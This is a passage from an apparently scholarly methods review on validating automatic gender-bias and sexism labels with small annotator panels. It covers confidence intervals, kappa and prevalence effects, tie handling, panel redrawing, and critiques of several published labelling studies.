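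If 2% of the 5,226 rejected comments were counter-stories, the model missed about 105. In a separate check against three annotators, its precision was 81%, which implies about 1,063 correct flags and a recall of 91%. Two misses in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 7%, so recall could be between 74% and 97%. The audit mixed two groups of comments, so its 2% does not strictly describe either, but the figure is still informative because the model rejected only four comments for each one it flagged. In the invented example, the same 2% would mean 1,980 misses and a recall of 29%.

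An audit of the last step also misses whatever earlier steps removed. Grossman and Cormack point out that the recalls of successive steps multiply, so three steps with recalls of 70%, 80% and 75% find only 42% of the relevant documents. In *MISO-BR*, Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026) describe their collection of Brazilian Portuguese texts labelled for misogyny. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash screened 614 comments before the three annotators saw them and discarded 259 as neutral. Nobody audited those 259, so the researchers say the recall of their procedure is unknown and recommend that anyone extending the collection check a random sample of them.

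Adding unflagged sentences to the panel's batch also helps hide the automatic labels from annotators, who would know every label if they knew that the batch contained only flagged sentences. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who can guess how a document was coded to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up the answers from its questioner.

### The margin of error

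A different random sample of 100 flagged sentences would probably have given a slightly different confirmation rate. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty: if researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A good choice for yes-or-no data is the Wilson interval, which *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) sets out. For an observed share p in a sample of n, it runs from the centre minus the half-width to the centre plus the half-width, where

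centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n),

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²),

and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

If 82 of 100 sentences are confirmed, the interval is centred on 80.8% with a half-width of 7.5 points, so it runs from about 73% to 88%. If 41 of 50 are confirmed, which is also 82%, the interval runs from about 69% to 90%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many sentences.

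The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when p is near 0 or 1. If the panel confirmed all 100 sentences, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would run from 96% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared the methods on simulated tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and Wilson's did better at every small sample size. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no data. When an audit finds no biased sentences, Wilson's upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 3.7% for n = 100. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) compares this limit to the rule of three.

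Confidence intervals become very wide when researchers divide a small sample into groups. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports a blind check of flagged model responses, grouped by the pattern that triggered the flag. The flags were right for 21 of 26 responses (81%), 10 of 12 (83%) and 5 of 7 (71%). The Wilson interval for the last group runs from 36% to 92%. The paper notes that none of the three results establishes a precision above 90%, and it keeps the patterns unchanged rather than revising them to fit the sample.

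These intervals account only for sampling error, not for the annotators' own errors, which can shift the confirmation rate by far more.

### Why 400 votes are not 400 observations

When four annotators each judge the same 100 sentences, the sample size is 100, even though they cast 400 votes. If 328 of the votes were for "biased", using 400 in the formula would give an interval from 78% to 85%, about half as wide as the interval for 100 sentences.

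That interval is too narrow because votes on the same sentence tend to agree. Under the formula used for correlated errors, four votes with a correlation of 0.4 count as about 1.8 independent votes, so the 400 votes count as about 182. If the panel is always unanimous, the correlation is 1 and the 400 votes count as exactly 100.

Even the figure of 182 applies only to the share of votes for "biased". The confirmation rate has one outcome per sentence, so its sample size is 100 however many people vote. Adding annotators can make the labels of those 100 sentences more reliable, but it provides no information about the 900 flagged sentences that nobody read.

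Sentences can also be related, for example when several come from the same article or author. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar case, reading tests with several questions about each passage. In small samples, neither the textbook interval nor the usual correction for such clusters contained the true value as often as it should. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters gave intervals that did so at every sample size.

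### Telling two labellers apart

Comparing the precision of two labellers takes more judged sentences than estimating the precision of one, because both figures are uncertain. The table shows how many flagged sentences from each labeller the panel would have to judge for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in precision, using a standard test at the 5% significance level.

| True precision of the two labellers | Sentences needed from each |
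|---|---|
| 82% and 92% | about 175 |
| 82% and 87% | about 820 |
| 82% and 85% | about 2,400 |

With only 100 sentences from each, the test would detect the five-point difference about one time in six.

Testing both labellers on the same sentences is more efficient than testing them on separate samples. Only sentences where exactly one labeller is right help show which is more accurate. If one labeller is five percentage points more accurate and exactly one is right on 10% of sentences, about 310 shared sentences are enough to detect the difference. If exactly one is right on 15%, about 470 are needed. Labellers flag different sentences, so a shared sample has to include sentences that one or both left unflagged.

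Gunturi and colleagues compared four language models on the same 100 comments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the annotators' majority on 86% and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, on 77%. If each model had judged a different set of 100 comments, chance could easily explain the gap. On the same comments, the gap is statistically significant only if exactly one of the two models matched the majority on about 20 comments or fewer. The researchers chose Claude because it scored best, and when scores are close, chance has usually helped the top scorer, so its 86% is probably a little too high.

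Passos and colleagues tested four simple classifiers on 180 texts and found accuracies between 65.6% and 67.8%. The best and worst were four texts apart, and the researchers declined to rank them. Their best models classified 150 of the 180 texts correctly, or 83%, with a Wilson interval from 77% to 88%. They advise that a test set of this size is too small to detect differences of less than about seven points.

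### Easy, disputed and enriched samples

A confidence interval assumes that the sample was drawn at random from the sentences the claim is about. A sample chosen another way can give a very different accuracy figure for the same labeller.

The clearest example comes from *Who Gets Unmasked?*, in which a language model labelled the protagonist's gender in machine-written stories, a simpler label than gender bias. Human annotators found the model right on 98.5% of 200 stories, 25 from each of eight experimental conditions. They also checked 100 stories that the model and a simple pronoun-counting program had labelled differently. The model was right on 72% of these, and the program on 23%.

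The model's two scores are consistent with the same overall performance. The two methods disagreed on only about 7% of stories, and the model scored 72% on those. If it were right on all the others, its overall accuracy would be 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.72, or 98%. Pooling the 300 stories would have given 90%, which isn't the model's accuracy on any real collection of stories.

Two methods that give a story different labels cannot both be right, so scores on disputed stories are bound to be low. Disputed stories are useful for comparing the methods for the same reason. The 100 disputed stories show clearly that the model is better than the pronoun counter, and a random sample would have needed about 1,400 stories to include 100 disputed ones.

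Easy sentences have the opposite effect. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid comments with an obvious label among the rest to check that their annotators were paying attention. They report that individual annotators labelled between 95.3% and 100% of these correctly, and that the majority label was right on all 450. This is good evidence that the annotators were paying attention, but it does not show that the majority was right about ordinary comments, since the annotators disagreed on a third of those.

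An accuracy figure also depends on the mix of categories in the sample. The Bluesky study sampled about 111 posts for each of nine labels. The researchers judged every sampled "porn" post unsafe, but only 51% of the "rude" ones. "Porn" accounts for about 70% of the posts that carry any of the nine labels. Weighting each label's precision by how often the service applied it raises overall precision from 83.7% to about 95%. A gender-bias check that sampled equal numbers of crude insults and patronizing compliments would need the same correction.

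The order of rows in a file can distort a sample. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) audited the first rows of each sample instead of drawing new rows at random. In one sample, five of the seven correctly flagged items were among the first 22 rows, so precision was 23% in those rows and 8.1% in the full sample.

Finally, researchers often add biased sentences to a test set because bias is rare. Half of the texts in the MISO-BR test set are misogynistic. One of the best models flagged 82.2% of those and 15.6% of the others, so its precision was 84%. If a share s of texts is misogynistic and the two rates stay the same, precision is

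0.822s / (0.822s + 0.156(1 − s)).

If 5% of replies are biased, a share Passos and colleagues call generous for replies to a public figure, precision falls to 22%. If 1% are biased, precision is 5%, so 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also reports precision at assumed shares of 1%, 5% and 10%.

Many of the misogynistic texts in MISO-BR came from a keyword search on the social network X, and many of the non-misogynistic ones came from an older collection, so a model could score well partly by recognizing where a text came from. The researchers do not know how much this contributes to the 83%, but they published the source of every text so that others can find out.

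### Dropping sentences without a clear majority

Researchers can also make a sample easier by dropping sentences on which the panel disagreed. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech data sets, found 48 that use a simple majority, 27 that bring in additional annotators and nine that discard disputed items.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses posts that three crowdworkers had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on the majority labels matched the majority on 80% of the posts where the crowdworkers were unanimous and on 58% of the rest. About half of the test posts fell into each group, so its overall accuracy was 69%. Testing the same classifier on only the unanimous posts would have raised its accuracy by 11 points.

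Dropping disputed posts also changes the mix of labels. The crowdworkers disagreed on 68% of offensive posts but only 36% of normal ones. Offensive posts made up 28% of the test data, but would make up only 18% if the disputed posts were dropped.

Careful annotators may still disagree, which weakens the argument that such items should be dropped because disagreement reflects carelessness. Muhumuza and colleagues tested this on posts that some crowdworkers called hateful and others merely offensive, using the words each had highlighted as reasons. In 73% of pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. This suggests that most had read the post carefully but drew the line between hateful and offensive differently, although with three annotators per post the study cannot rule out some errors.

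Passos and colleagues kept their disputed texts because, they write, requiring unanimity would have left texts whose misogyny was more explicit and raised every model's score. Their annotators were unanimous on 687 of 816 texts. The other 129 included irony, quoted insults and remarks such as "Que mulher besta!!" ("What a stupid woman!!"). They recorded whether each label was unanimous, so others can calculate results with or without the disputed texts.

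A check with four annotators can be equally transparent if it reports ties separately. Suppose 82 of the 100 sentences were confirmed, 11 were tied and seven had at most one vote for "biased". Readers who are given all three counts can see that the result is 82% if every tied sentence is unbiased and 93% if every one is biased.

### How kappa depends on the share of biased sentences

The choice of sentences affects agreement scores as well. Suppose two annotators each judge 90% of biased and 90% of unbiased sentences correctly, and err independently. If half of 100 sentences are biased, their answers will on average look like this:

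| | Second annotator: biased | Second annotator: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: biased | 41 | 9 |
| First annotator: not biased | 9 | 41 |

If 95 of the 100 are biased, as might happen in a sample of flagged sentences from a very precise labeller, the same annotators will on average produce this:

| | Second annotator: biased | Second annotator: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: biased | 77 | 9 |
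| First annotator: not biased | 9 | 5 |

Raw agreement is 82% in both tables. The agreement expected by chance is 50% in the first but 76% in the second, where each annotator answers "biased" 86% of the time. Kappa is therefore 0.64 in the first table and 0.25 in the second, although the annotators are equally good in both.

Published checks contain more extreme cases. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked a model's outputs, most of which were correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings where the annotators gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time.

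Adding biased sentences has the reverse effect. In the study by Passos and colleagues, three annotators agreed on 89.5% of judgments, against 50.3% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.79. Passos and colleagues warn that chance agreement would be much higher in a natural sample, so their kappa is not comparable with values from collections sampled differently. By a rough calculation, independent annotators who misjudged 5.6% of misogynistic texts and 5.6% of other texts would reach the same agreement and kappa on a balanced sample. If only 5% of the texts were misogynistic, their kappa would be about 0.42.

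Some researchers therefore report other scores alongside kappa. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) uses two, prevalence-adjusted kappa and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, prevalence-adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, or 0.64 for both tables. Gwet's AC1 replaces kappa's estimate of chance agreement with 2m(1 − m), where m is the average share of "biased" answers. It is 0.64 for the first table and 0.76 for the second.

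These scores can be high even when annotators ignore the sentences. Two annotators who did so and randomly answered "biased" 90% of the time would also agree on 82% of the sentences. Their prevalence-adjusted kappa would be 0.64 and their AC1 0.78, both higher than for the careful annotators. Their ordinary kappa would be zero. So a low kappa on flagged sentences may mean that the annotators are poor, or only that the sample contains too few unbiased sentences to show that they are good.

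The annotators in *Fallacy Benchmarks* judged mostly valid arguments. This imbalance lowered kappa, so the paper reports an AC1 of 0.69. The researchers had also hidden eight known fallacies among the arguments. Two annotators caught seven and the third caught six, so they were not simply approving everything.

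## Published checks of gender-bias labels by small panels

### Majorities with little agreement

In 2019, Hitti and colleagues searched nine books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, for Gender Generalizations, such as "his" used for any programmer. The books included the Boy Scouts Handbook, The Federalist Papers and a beekeeping manual, and contained 55,966 sentences. The automatic labeller first linked each pronoun to the words it might refer to. It then removed sentences without a gendered pronoun, sentences whose pronoun referred to a named person or to a gendered word such as "sister", and sentences whose pronouns were linked only to other pronouns. That left 1,627 candidate sentences.

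Crowdworkers labelled each candidate sentence as a Gender Generalization, not a Gender Generalization, or a problematic sentence. Hitti and colleagues discarded 1,242 of the 6,123 votes because they came from workers who had answered fewer than 80% of the test questions correctly. That left 4,881 votes, exactly three for each of 1,627 sentences. By majority vote, 808 sentences were biased and 819 were not. All three workers agreed on 637 sentences and split two to one on the other 990.

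These counts are enough to work out how often two workers agreed. A two-to-one vote counts as one-third agreement, because only one of the three pairs agrees, so average pairwise agreement was

(637 + 990 × 1/3) / 1,627 = 967 / 1,627, or 59.4%.

Hitti and colleagues report an "inter-rater reliability" of 61.14% without naming the statistic. The figure is close to the raw agreement of 59.4%. If the votes are treated as a choice between two labels, chance agreement is at least 50%, so kappa can be at most (0.594 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.19. A reader who took the reported figure for a kappa of 0.61 would greatly overestimate the workers' agreement.

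Three workers voting by coin toss would confirm half the candidates, almost exactly the observed rate of 49.7%. But they would be unanimous on only about 25% of sentences, and the actual workers were unanimous on 39%, so the votes do contain some information. The share of candidates confirmed also varied widely between books, from 27% in *The Federalist Papers* to 64% in *Business Hints for Men and Women*.

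Because agreement was low, Hitti and colleagues had 108 of the labelled sentences checked again, 12 from each book. They do not say who checked them. The majority label was right on 75% of the sentences: 70.4% of the "biased" labels and 79.6% of the "not biased" ones. The original votes imply a similar figure. The workers were unanimous on 39% of sentences. If half the candidate sentences were biased and the workers erred independently and at the same rate on both kinds, each worker was right about 72% of the time and the majority about 81%. A sample of 108 is too small to distinguish 75% from 81%. The implied 72% is below the 80% that workers needed on the test questions, which suggests that the test questions were easier than the sentences in the books.

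The re-check also showed why the majority made mistakes. Sentences wrongly labelled as Gender Generalizations often contained another kind of gender bias, so the workers had answered a broader question than the one they were given. The Gender Generalizations that the majority missed tended to be long sentences with several pronouns referring to different people.

Taking 12 sentences from each book gave the short books a lot of weight. Magna Carta, with about 18 candidates, counted as much toward the 75% as an annotated US Constitution with about 480. If the re-check's error rates held for all 1,627 candidates, about 239 of the 808 "biased" labels would be wrong, and the workers would have missed about 167 biased sentences. The total would fall only to 736 because these errors largely offset each other, but they would all still affect a classifier trained on the individual labels, which Hitti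 and colleagues hoped to build.

They concluded that Gender Generalizations were rare and made up less than 5% of each book. The labels cannot establish this, because nobody read the 54,339 sentences that the filters removed. For example, the filters would have discarded a sentence that used "he" to refer to "the citizen" in the previous sentence. The filters also worked badly on film reviews, where most of the candidates they kept were about particular actors, directors or characters.

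### Choosing a labeller by its accuracy

More recent checks have used panels to compare language models. Mousavian and colleagues collected their 893 search passages by running 40 queries through four retrieval systems. Three crowdworkers labelled each passage male, female or neutral, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.575. The researchers then compared the majority labels with those of five language models, using up to four kinds of prompt per model, for a total of 16 model-prompt combinations.

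Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one example in its prompt did best, matching the panel on 81.5% of passages with a kappa of 0.57. GPT-4o, prompted to explain its reasoning, matched the panel on 80.3%, only 11 passages fewer, but its kappa was 0.46. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here because always answering "neutral" would match the panel on about 72% of passages. Mixtral, with three examples in its prompt, also reached 72%, but its kappa was 0.07.

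Mousavian and colleagues also tested an older method that judges neutrality by counting gendered words. On these passages, it had an accuracy of 78.4% and a kappa of 0.39. Only three of the 16 language-model combinations had a higher accuracy, and only four had a higher kappa. The researchers still concluded that the language models' labels agreed better with human judgments. The improvement they report comes from the best of the 16 combinations, which they chose using the same passages. The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, because the older method only had to separate neutral passages from the rest. The language models did much better on a second data set, where 15 of the 16 combinations had a higher kappa than the word-counting method.

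Annotators had to get 80% of the hidden test questions right, but each batch contained only one such question, so the screening was weaker than it sounds. The paper reports 54 batches, three annotators per batch and 180 annotators in total. These figures are slightly inconsistent, but they imply that most annotators judged a single batch. To pass, those annotators had to answer one question with three possible answers, which they could guess correctly a third of the time.

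A panel of four can also produce ties. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) had six AI models write stories about a man and a woman, such as a career consultant and a client. Language models then judged which character had higher social status and which was the main character, meaning the one who did more to resolve the conflict or lead the cooperation. They also listed each character's strengths and weaknesses, to show whether the portrayal was two-sided. Xu and Wang then calculated gender bias from how often the answers favoured the man or the woman.

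To check the judges, two women and two men independently labelled 100 randomly chosen stories under the same instructions. A majority vote then gave the reference labels for two of the judges.

| Question | Fleiss' kappa among annotators | GLM-4-9B: accuracy (kappa) | Mistral-Small-24B: accuracy (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher status | 0.71 | 82% (0.68) | 86% (0.73) |
| Two-sided portrayal | 0.71 | 78% (0.61) | 80% (0.78) |
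| Main character | 0.68 | 70% (0.53) | 69% (0.51) |

Xu and Wang give no rule for a two-to-two vote. On status and main character, annotators could also answer that the story did not settle the question, so votes could split two, one and one.

The published kappas limit how common ties could have been. With two possible answers and a kappa of 0.71, an average pair of annotators disagreed on at most 14.5% of judgments. When four annotators split two to two, four of the six pairs disagree, so at most about 22% of judgments were ties. If the annotators had erred independently and at the same rate, about 3% would have been ties. The rule for handling ties could change the judges' accuracy by many points if 22% of judgments were ties, but would hardly matter at 3%.

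One of the other figures looks wrong. Mistral's accuracy of 80% and kappa of 0.78 on two-sided portrayal can both be right only if the agreement expected by chance was about 10%, which is not plausible with so few possible answers. GLM's scores on the same question imply 42%.

Xu and Wang describe both judges' agreement with the panel as substantial, but agreement on the main character was only moderate on the usual scale, where kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. All six models gave the leading part to women more often than to men, one of the study's most consistent findings. The two judges agreed on the direction of this difference but not on its size. For stories by the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the correlation between being male and being the main character was −0.10 in GLM's labels and −0.33 in Mistral's.

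The judges misidentified the main character in about three stories in ten, and the effect on the measured gender difference depends on whether their mistakes favoured one gender. Mistakes unrelated to gender would make the true difference look smaller, while a habit of picking the woman when in doubt would exaggerate the difference or even create it. The published accuracy figures do not separate stories with a male lead from those with a female lead, so readers cannot tell from them whether the mistakes favoured one gender.

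In their more cautious main conclusion, Xu and Wang recommend using the judges to compare models with one another, and their results on status support this. The rankings of the six models based on GLM's and Mistral's labels matched, except for one neighbouring pair, even though the two sets of labels gave different gaps for GPT-4o. Its stories gave women the higher status 13 percentage points more often than men according to GLM's labels, and 25 points more often according to Mistral's.

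### Panels that answer a different question

A panel can do its work well without testing the researchers' claim. In *Data Bias According to Bipol*, Pagliai, van Boven and colleagues (2024) wanted to test an assumption behind a large data set for training bias detectors, namely that toxic comments contain social bias, such as gender or racial bias. Three annotators judged 200 comments drawn at random from the data set's 1.7 million English training examples.

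Pagliai and colleagues chose their sample size to give a margin of error of seven percentage points at 95% confidence, for which the standard calculation, 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.07², gives 196. This is good practice, but their quality control was much looser. They mixed in 30 comments on which the original annotators had been unanimous and required each new annotator to get at least 16 right. If there were two possible answers, an annotator guessing at random would have a 43% chance of passing.

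They concluded that the check confirmed the assumption that toxic comments contain bias. If this means only that some toxic comments are biased, a small panel can easily show it with a few clear examples. To use toxicity as a label for bias, a researcher would need to know what share of toxic comments are biased and what share of non-toxic comments are too.

*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) has a wider gap between its check and its claim. Six language models wrote 23,400 short texts in the voices of Indian workers, such as a nurse's care report or a bus driver's schedule. Most prompts gave the worker a personality trait, such as narcissism, and the rest gave none. A program scored each sentence by whether its meaning was closer to a set of male or female stereotypes, and each text received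 the score of its most extreme sentence.

Three annotators read 50 pairs of texts in English and 50 in Hindi. Both texts in a pair were about a worker of the same occupation and gender, but only one came from a prompt with a personality trait. The annotators chose the text with more gender stereotyping and could not answer "neither". Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.66 in English and 0.69 in Hindi. The majority chose the text from the prompt with the personality trait in 33 English pairs (66%) and 36 Hindi pairs (72%).

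If the trait made no difference, a result at least as lopsided as 33 of 50 would occur only about 3% of the time. The panel's choices therefore support the claim that personality prompts make texts seem more stereotyped. They do not validate the automatic score, although Kumar and colleagues present them as doing so, because the 66% and 72% do not depend on the score. Validating it would require testing whether the score and the panel picked the same text in each pair, and Kumar and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

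The annotators' instructions may also have influenced the result. In all three worked examples, the correct answer was the text whose narrator was withdrawn or felt overlooked, and the other text was a businesslike account of the job. One example featured a male bus conductor who avoided small talk. Annotators who learned this pattern might choose texts with more personality, whether or not the texts were gendered.

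Kumar and colleagues describe the effect as stronger in Hindi, but the difference is three pairs out of 50, which could easily be due to chance. In their analysis of the automatic scores, by contrast, personality traits made more difference in English.

### A random sample of parliamentary speeches

Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, checked their automatic labels on a random sample of flagged and unflagged speeches. A keyword search found 6,531 House of Commons speeches that mentioned women and voting. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, labelled each speaker's position on women's political rights and then marked any hostile or benevolent sexism in the relevant speeches. Two researchers independently judged 300 of the 6,531, with the surrounding speeches for context. The median speech was 890 words, and the work took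 each researcher about 40 hours.

The two annotators often disagreed about sexism. Their kappa was 0.30 for hostile sexism, 0.27 for benevolent sexism and 0.34 for sexism of either kind. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because they reached a kappa of 0.64 on the speaker's position.

Two annotators cannot form a majority when they disagree, so they settled their differences by discussion. In a 1913 speech, F. E. Smith said that no one dared fight an election on votes for women. One annotator read this as opposition with hostile sexism, and the other as support without sexism. They agreed on the second reading, giving Smith the benefit of the doubt. In 1923, a speaker supported women police officers, but only for special kinds of work. One annotator marked hostile sexism and the other benevolent sexism, and the final label included both.

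After discussion, the annotators counted 66 of the 300 speeches as sexist. Claude had flagged 39. Its kappa against the resolved labels was 0.49, higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, although discussion had by then removed their disagreements from the labels. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| | Annotators: sexist | Annotators: not sexist |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude | 30 | 9 |
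| Not flagged | 36 | 225 |

Precision was 77%, but recall was only 45%. Accuracy was 85%, just seven points higher than a program that flagged nothing would have scored.

Given these figures, Khursheed and colleagues warn that their estimates of how common sexism was are probably too low. They also repeated their main comparison using only the human labels. Claude had found sexism in 54% of speeches against women's political rights and 21% of speeches in favour, while the human annotators found it in 77% (23 of 30) and 38% (36 of 96). Opponents were still twice as likely to use sexist language, down from 2.6 times as likely on Claude's labels. This may be because Claude misses more of the sexism in supportive speeches, which is usually benevolent, but 30 opposing speeches are too few to be sure.

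The comparison based on human labels avoids Claude's errors, but it relies entirely on two people who often disagreed before their discussion, and another pair might have resolved the same speeches differently. The 45% recall also applies only to speeches that the keyword search found. In a 1920 speech, a Mr. Hopkins joked that babies might be given the vote next, but the search missed it because "vote" was too far from "women" in the text.

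### Intervals, ties and votes

The table compares the checks. Its intervals are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the published figures, except for the margin that Pagliai and colleagues set in advance.

| Check | Texts judged | Annotators and rule | Kappa among annotators | Main result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitti and colleagues | 1,627 sentences, 108 of them re-checked | Three crowdworkers, majority | At most 0.19 | Majority right on 75% | 66–82% |
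| Pagliai and colleagues | 200 comments | Three annotators | Used scores without a correction for chance | Toxic comments contain bias | ±7 points, planned |
| Mousavian and colleagues | 893 passages | Three crowdworkers, majority; an expert for three-way splits | 0.58 | Best model 82% accurate | 79–84% |
| Xu and Wang | 100 stories | Four annotators, majority | 0.68 to 0.71 | Mistral 86% accurate on status, 69% on main character | 78–91%, 59–77% |
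| Kumar and colleagues | 50 pairs in each language | Three annotators, forced choice, majority | 0.66 and 0.69 | Personality text chosen in 66% (English) and 72% (Hindi) | 52–78%, 58–83% |
| Khursheed and colleagues | 300 speeches | Two researchers, discussion | 0.34 | Precision 77%, recall 45% | 62–87%, 34–57% |

None of the other five papers gives a confidence interval for the results in the table. Xu and Wang come closest, reporting standard deviations of one to three percentage points across four runs of each judge on the same 100 stories. These show how consistent each judge is, but its accuracy could easily change by eight or nine points on a different set of 100 stories. The narrow interval for Mousavian and colleagues is probably too optimistic, because it doesn't account for their picking the best of 16 combinations or for many passages answering the same query.

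Only Hitti and colleagues restricted the panel to texts that the automatic labeller had selected. Mousavian and colleagues had annotators judge every passage they collected, so their data allow precision and recall to be calculated for each gender label, but they mainly report accuracy and kappa. Khursheed and colleagues report precision and recall directly. Only the recall figure shows that the model missed more than half of the sexist speeches.

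The papers also differ in how much they report about the votes. Hitti and colleagues give the number of unanimous and split sentences, so readers can tell that their 61.14% is not a kappa. Kumar and colleagues report unanimous choices in 76% of English pairs and 82% of Hindi pairs, which is consistent with their kappas. Khursheed and colleagues print several disputed speeches with both annotators' original labels and the reasons for the final one. Mousavian and colleagues, like Xu and Wang, report agreement only as kappa, so readers cannot tell how many labels were decided by a bare majority.

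None of these checks has a stated three-of-four threshold. Xu and Wang had four annotators, but a three-of-four rule would not have suited all their questions. If annotators split evenly on which of two characters has higher status, there is no default answer like "not biased", and choosing the man or the woman would affect the measure of gender bias.

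## What changes when the panel is enlarged, redrawn or asked again

Most of the checks described so far used one panel, once. Other annotators might have answered differently, as might the same annotators on another day. A few studies have collected enough votes to estimate how much this variation affects a panel's labels.

### Asking the same people again

Three native speakers labelled each of the 6,731 comments in Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic dataset, with a different trio for each of three dialects. The researchers also mixed 96 comments from earlier batches into later sessions. On average, individual annotators repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time. The majority label stayed the same for 92 of the 96 comments (95.8%, with a Wilson interval from 90% to 98%).

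Majority labels should change somewhat less often than individual ones. Suppose every annotator changes 6.6% of labels at random. A unanimous label then flips only if at least two of the three annotators change their minds, which happens about 1% of the time. A two-to-one label usually flips if either annotator in the majority changes their mind, which happens about 12% of the time. With the study's mix of unanimous and split votes, 4.9% of majority labels would change, close to the observed 4.2%.

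Wavering explains only a small part of the disagreement between annotators. An average pair disagreed on about 23% of comments. Assuming the repeated comments were typical, the pair would still have disagreed on about 19% if nobody had wavered. This remaining disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, which asking the same people again cannot reveal.

### Drawing different people

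Those differences can be large. In the 2024 data from EXIST, a research competition on detecting sexism in tweets, six people judged each tweet. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, analysed the 348 people who judged the 3,260 English tweets. The share of tweets each person called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% and averaged 41.8%. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the annotators by their labelling habits into a strict group of 75 people, who called 21.5% of tweets sexist on average, a middle group of 224 (43.8%) and a lenient group of 49 (63.5%). "Lenient" here means quick to call a tweet sexist.

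A short calculation shows how this could affect a panel of four. Suppose everyone would rank the tweets in the same order, from most to least sexist, and people differ only in where they draw the line. Strict annotators call the top 21.5% of tweets sexist, middle ones the top 43.8% and lenient ones the top 63.5%. Under a three-of-four rule, a panel confirms a tweet only if its second-strictest member calls the tweet sexist. A panel with at least two strict members therefore confirms 21.5% of tweets, one with at least three lenient members confirms 63.5%, and any other panel confirms 43.8%.

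For four people drawn at random from the 348, the chances of these results are about 20%, 1% and 79%. Two researchers who followed the same procedure with different panels would therefore confirm different shares of the same tweets about one time in three. Usually, one would report about 22 sexist tweets in 100 and the other about 44.

The calculation is rough, partly because the EXIST annotators did not all judge the same tweets. Each group of six judged about 57 tweets that nobody else saw, so a person who labelled few tweets sexist may be strict or may have received few sexist tweets. In one group, all six people belonged to the strict cluster. If strict people had been scattered at random over the 58 groups, the chance of any group being entirely strict would have been below 1%, so this group's tweets were probably milder than most.

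Differences between batches are unlikely to explain most of the variation, however. If the organisers assigned tweets at random, the share of sexist tweets in a batch of 57 would have a standard deviation of only six or seven percentage points, but the strict and lenient groups are 42 points apart. Mohammadi and colleagues also trained three copies of a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, each mainly on one group's labels. The copies labelled 21.4%, 43.3% and 64.6% of the same 342 new tweets as sexist. This suggests that the groups do judge differently, though a model can also learn how often "sexist" occurs in its training labels.

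In the Arabic study, by contrast, all three annotators for a dialect judged the same comments. Their votes divided as follows.

| Votes for "sexist" | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 37.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 19.5% | 15.1% | 13.6% | 16.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 18.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| 3 of 3 | 24.4% | 20.1% | 28.0% | 24.3% |

By majority vote, 42.3% of comments were labelled sexist. Requiring a unanimous vote would have reduced that to 24.3%, and requiring only one vote would have raised it to 58.4%.

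These counts also allow an estimate of how a new panel would label the comments, assuming that the share of native speakers who would call a comment "sexist" follows a beta distribution across comments (a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1). When fitted to the pooled votes, this distribution reproduces each figure in the last column to within two percentage points. It implies that a new panel of three would give a different majority label to about 16% of comments, roughly four times the rate at which the same panel changed its own labels. Two panels of five would differ on about 13%, and two panels of four using a three-of-four rule would differ on about 14%.

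This estimate treats the nine annotators as if they were chosen at random from the speakers of their dialects, but they were not. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan a direct test in which new Egyptian annotators will relabel a random sample of the Egyptian comments.

Redrawing the panel can also change how accurate a labeller looks. The three Moroccan annotators called between 33% and 55% of comments sexist. On the Moroccan test set, GPT-5.6 Terra matched the two more lenient annotators on 83–85% of comments but the strictest one on only 73%. The researchers had also trained two smaller Arabic language models, AraBERT and MARBERT, on the annotators' labels, and each model's agreement rates with the three annotators differed by at most three percentage points. A panel of people like the strictest annotator would therefore have given GPT-5.6 Terra a much lower score, but would probably have changed the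 smaller models' scores much less.

### Labeller errors and close votes

A single accuracy figure covers both comments on which most readers agree and comments on which another panel might easily vote the other way. Across the test sets, the labels from GPT-5.6 Terra, AraBERT and MARBERT differed from the majority label on 30–45% of comments with a two-to-one vote, compared with 9–23% of comments with a unanimous vote.

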